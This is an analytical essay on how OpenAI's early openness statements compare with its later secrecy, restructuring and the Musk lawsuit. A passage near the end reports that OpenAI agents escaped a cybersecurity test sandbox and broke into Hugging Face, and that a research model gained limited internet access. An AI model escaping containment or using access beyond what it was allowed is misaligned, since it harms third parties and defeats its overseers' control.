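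The definition of "open" is nearly the same in the AMA and Sutskever's email, so OpenAI did not invent it years later to excuse secrecy. Publication is also a temporary policy in both. They differ in how likely that policy was to change. Readers of the AMA learned that OpenAI might hold something back if it ran into a particular danger. Sutskever had told his colleagues that he expected OpenAI to become less open as it made progress, whether or not any single discovery was alarming. Brockman had received that email when he told the forum that the future was very hard to predict. His answer was true but incomplete, since he could have told a user who asked about this exact tension that the research director already expected to share less. Futurism's editing is unlikely to explain the difference, which doesn't depend on any one word.

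Recruitment is also missing from the published answers. Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes from the email that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That is a little too strong a conclusion to draw from one short message, but recruitment is the only reason for sharing that Sutskever gave in it. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in the main text of a post about Musk, it stopped just before the clause about recruitment. The motive is ordinary. Bostrom notes that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives any laboratory that wants the best researchers a reason to be open, apart from altruism.

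Sutskever's reply also leaves Alexander's argument partly unanswered. To become less open as AI gets closer, OpenAI would have to know that AI was getting closer, and a hard takeoff might give little warning. OpenAI also could not take back what it had already published.

### The board plan and the replies to Wired

The founders had considered holding back dangerous work well before Hassabis wrote. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. On 20 November he proposed a specific rule, in an email that OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Musk replied about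 the link to Y Combinator and the legal structure but did not mention the release rule. It is unclear whether the rule was adopted.

Alexander had ended his essay hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had described one to Musk four weeks earlier, a board veto. Yet at the launch he told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", which is incompatible with such a veto. The closest public hint of it was the phrase "as is possible safely" in the launch post, which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the next day. None of the published AMA answers mentions the veto, though it would have answered the question about danger much more concretely than a promise to be thoughtful.

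By March 2016 Brockman was willing to be somewhat more explicit. When a Wired fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away *all* of its research, he sent Musk a draft reply, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that humanity's best chance against a malicious AI was to put the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. Brockman repeated that many about equally capable agents could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk replied six hours later that the draft sounded good.

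The founders did not hide the possibility of secrecy, and Brockman was willing to tell a national magazine about it. He still presented it only as something that might happen, and he did not mention recruitment. He also promised that OpenAI would in all cases give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Outsiders can check whether a laboratory has published a paper or released its code, but checking whether it has given away the benefits is much harder, and Brockman did not explain how anyone could do it.

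## Whether OpenAI's later secrecy broke with these answers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not publish the model's parameters or disclose how many there were. People who have tried to explain the change from "quite open" disagree about whether OpenAI broke a promise, changed a tactic or corrected a mistake.

Musk says OpenAI's secrecy broke a promise. In a 2023 tweet, which Fortune quoted, he wrote that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit and that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". His August 2024 lawsuit was narrower. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists two claims at trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, both about turning a charity into a business. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees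 also accused the company of going back on its founding commitments. They were defending the commitment to nonprofit control, and they addressed the letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce that commitment.

OpenAI holds that sharing the science was always a tactic. In a March 2024 post, it published Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016 and wrote that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post lists Altman and four AMA participants (Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba) among its authors.

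A year earlier, Sutskever had given a different explanation. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent of The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AGI is a bad idea if it is going to be unbelievably potent.

### What OpenAI changed between 2018 and 2026

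OpenAI became more secretive gradually. In April 2018 it said in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns. The first prominent case of OpenAI holding work back came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs of text. OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

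OpenAI changed its structure in the same year because it needed money. According to its 2024 post, the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. Donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million in all. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology.

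When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it still published the number of parameters and the make-up of the training data, but it sold access to the model instead of releasing the parameters. The first reason it gave was that sales would pay for research. It also said that the model was too large for most people to run and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. That September, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

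OpenAI withheld more about GPT-4, writing in the technical report that it would give no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Kahn (2023) spoke to several of the researchers on the day of the release and reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says…* that they would discuss their methods only in general terms.

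OpenAI later became somewhat more open again, and the first sign came in another Reddit AMA. On 31 January 2025 a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights (a model's trained parameters) and publishing some research. VICE quotes his reply that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though not everyone there agreed and it was not the highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) connects the remark to the shock of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose open-weight models had just come close to OpenAI's best. That August OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but not their training data. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and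 judged that they stayed below its threshold for high risk.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and, as Daily Journal reports, owns about a quarter of the company.

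OpenAI's leading models have stayed closed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman was asked about the size and architecture of Astra, the company's new model. He said that OpenAI was not discussing internal details. The only figure he gave was for the training run, the company's first on more than 100,000 graphics processors.

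### The AMA answers against the record

| Statement in the AMA | What OpenAI did later | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing papers and code is the best strategy today | Withheld almost all technical detail of GPT-4 in 2023; released gpt-oss in 2025 | The practice reversed, within the limits of "today" |
| Proprietary work will be a very rare exception | Licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in 2020; has kept its leading models proprietary since | Badly |
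| Most research will use public datasets | Kept GPT-2's dataset private; disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's | Badly, for the main models |
| OpenAI will be open about changes of approach | Announced the main changes; published the January 2016 email only in 2024 | Mostly well |
| Safety comes first if it conflicts with openness | Held back the full GPT-2 for nine months | Well, but the harder conflicts lay elsewhere |
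| An ethics committee will grow from Musk and Altman | Formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 | Late, and with a narrower remit |

OpenAI moved far from Zaremba's answer about data. It trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Anybody could read the pages, but other researchers had to rebuild the collection themselves. For GPT-4, OpenAI also used material that outsiders could not gather. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead its alignment team, told Kahn that some of the feedback used to refine the model came from ChatGPT users' experience, and that GPT-4 had generated some of its own training conversations. Kahn thought rivals might find this advantage hard to match. In 2023 Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the number of parameters private.

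OpenAI took more than eight years to set up stronger oversight than its seed committee of two donors, Musk and Altman. Musk left the board in February 2018, and it is unclear whether the two ever met as a committee. The committee that OpenAI's board formed in May 2024 again included Altman, who was by then the chief executive whose decisions it would review. He left it that September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. It covers safety and security rather than ethics in general.

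Brockman had promised only that safety would take priority over openness if the two conflicted irreconcilably. GPT-2 presented such a conflict, and OpenAI chose caution. Since then safety has mostly competed with speed and money, which his answer did not cover. OpenAI spent about six months after training GPT-4 making it safer and easier to use before releasing it. Its record looks worse in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, or isolated environment. The interviewer replied that nobody had tested the sandbox well enough, and asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to test its defences earlier. Brockman conceded that a couple of months before "could have also been the time", but said weaker models would have found less.

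OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, it attributed the later pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. California sued the company on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation, still untested, that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up speed for safety, at least after something has gone wrong.

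### A promise or a tactic

OpenAI has the stronger case on the wording of the AMA. Brockman called everything except the mission a tactic, and Sutskever described publication as the strategy for "today". Even the line about rare exceptions was about what OpenAI would do at the time, and Brockman added that the future was hard to predict. Readers had good reason to expect OpenAI to publish code for years, but nobody promised in the published answers that it would always do so.

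Musk is especially poorly placed to claim that OpenAI broke a promise, because he answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote in an email that OpenAI need not share the science. OpenAI also says that in late 2017 he wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive in a for-profit version of the lab, and then suggested merging it into Tesla. But his reply to Sutskever shows only what he understood. Recruits, researchers and the public had the launch post and the AMA to go on, and they did not see the email until 2024.

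Treating everything else as a tactic also leaves the mission as OpenAI's only fixed commitment, and OpenAI has reworded the mission more than once. On Reddit, the immutable goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. On a later mission page, it was to build safe AGI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In the Charter, it became ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The three versions are similar, and Brockman still told Stratechery that the "mission is invariant" while OpenAI had "innovated so much on corporate structure". But it is hard to think of a publishing policy that any of them would rule out.

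In its 2024 post, OpenAI cited wide use of its products as evidence that it was keeping to its mission. It pointed to a free version of ChatGPT with hundreds of millions of users and to a Rhode Island hospital group that had used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms at a sixth-grade reading level. This fits Sutskever's 2016 definition of "open" as shared benefit. But with published code, users can also inspect it, change it and keep it if the company changes its prices or terms.

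The tactic defence works less well for the corporate structure. When OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. The letter *Not for Private Gain* compares this to a crew binding itself to the mast, and lists the safeguards that Altman described to Congress in May 2023, among them nonprofit control, a mostly independent board, capped profits and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI. OpenAI had presented these as limits on its own future choices, not as tactics it could later change. In May 2025, a few weeks after the letter, it dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but still went ahead with removing the profit cap.

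Sutskever's "we were wrong" fits neither account well. In 2023 he rejected open-sourcing a system as powerful as AGI, but he had already rejected that in his email seven years earlier. If OpenAI had always planned to share less as AI got closer, it was following that plan in 2023 and had no mistake to admit. He may have meant that the early publishing was also a mistake, or that OpenAI's public message was. Either reading is hard to reconcile with the post he helped write a year later, which described closing as what the founders had agreed to do. He also expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but less than two years later his former chief executive said nearly the opposite on Reddit.

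### Safety or competition

The founders' reservations in 2015 and 2016 were almost all about danger, and OpenAI wrote of safety and security in its Charter. But when Vincent asked about GPT-4, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable.

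This answer is the strongest evidence that OpenAI departed from what the team had told the forum, because it is clear and comes from the person best placed to give it. The only commercial exception Brockman had described was the rare piece of proprietary code for a collaboration, which is different in kind from keeping the flagship model's design from rivals.

One could defend the secrecy as an indirect safety measure. Bostrom had argued that a developer with a long lead can take more time over safety, so a laboratory that hides its methods may be slowing a dangerous race. Sutskever did not make this argument to either journalist. He told Vincent that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, that many companies wanted to do the same, and that one could see the secrecy as "a maturation of the field".

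The secrecy also had drawbacks for safety. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people cannot judge where a model will fail without knowing what it learned from, and compared the problem to that of a self-driving car trained without snow. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models had merit, and said that OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thought that OpenAI had good reasons but that individual companies should not be making such decisions. The 2016 answers were open to the same objection, because they also left the decisions to OpenAI.

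OpenAI's old mission page is much harder to reconcile with the secrecy around GPT-4 than the AMA is. The surviving copy is undated, but it gives a full-time staff of 60 and still names Musk as a sponsor, which suggests roughly 2017. On that page, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to create formal processes in the long term for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This is firmer than anything in the published AMA answers because it isn't qualified by the word "today" and it accepts secrecy for safety but not for private benefit.

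By 2023 OpenAI had investors and employees with a financial stake in its success, so protecting GPT-4 from competitors clearly brought some private benefit, even with a cap on returns. OpenAI could reply that this protection raised money for its mission, and before 2019 that might have been enough. Of OpenAI's early statements about openness, this one is the best candidate for a broken promise.

### How openly OpenAI announced the change

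Brockman's promise to be transparent about changes in OpenAI's approach has held up better than critics of the secrecy might expect. OpenAI warned in the Charter that it would publish less, gave its reasons for holding back GPT-2, admitted in 2020 that money was one reason for selling access to GPT-3, and listed in the GPT-4 report what it left out. Schmidt complained on Twitter that the report "proudly" declared it was disclosing nothing about the training set, but this was an omission OpenAI had openly acknowledged.

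In its Charter, OpenAI told readers to expect more secrecy for safety reasons, but its secrecy five years later was mainly for competitive reasons. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever announced that it had given up the rule against private benefit. The most informative statement of its intentions was Sutskever's expectation that it would share less as it made progress. That statement became public only eight years later, when OpenAI needed it as a defence against Musk.

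### What the jury decided

The May 2026 verdict against Musk did not settle any of this because the jury, according to Fortune (2026), did not rule on the merits. The nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury's finding, citing a substantial amount of evidence, and dismissed the claims as untimely.

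Those questions concerned what Musk knew and when. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports the finding that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued. That was the cut-off for the first count, and The American Bazaar gives later dates for the other two, the last in August 2022. All three dates are before GPT-4, so the finding has no bearing on the secrecy of 2023. It does suggest that an attentive former insider could see OpenAI's turn towards profit.

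In its October 2025 request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) had also argued that Musk had no standing to bring the charitable-trust claim and that no such trust existed. At trial, its lawyers added that his donations were not specific enough to create one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury did not decide any of these arguments. Musk's complaint that he lost on a "calendar technicality" is therefore a fair description of the ruling, but it is not evidence that he would otherwise have won.

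Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The jury's verdict was advisory, which could matter on appeal. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, which would leave the judge's own decision to review. Even a complete victory for Musk would establish only what OpenAI owed in return for his donations, and no one has gone to court over what its researchers led the readers of r/MachineLearning to expect.

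### Who has quoted the AMA since

Apart from Futurism's selection, examples of anyone quoting the AMA are hard to find. Vincent contrasted GPT-4's secrecy with the launch post, which promised to build value for everyone and to "freely collaborate". *Not for Private Gain* draws on the same post, the Charter and later remarks by Altman and Brockman, while OpenAI used the private emails.

OpenAI's choice of evidence is a little odd. To show that "open" had never meant sharing all the science, it published a message that four people had seen at the time and that included an unflattering clause about recruitment. Sutskever had given almost the same definition in the public AMA a week after writing that message. The AMA would have been better evidence that OpenAI had told outsiders as well as Musk, although it also included Brockman's phrase "very rare exceptions".
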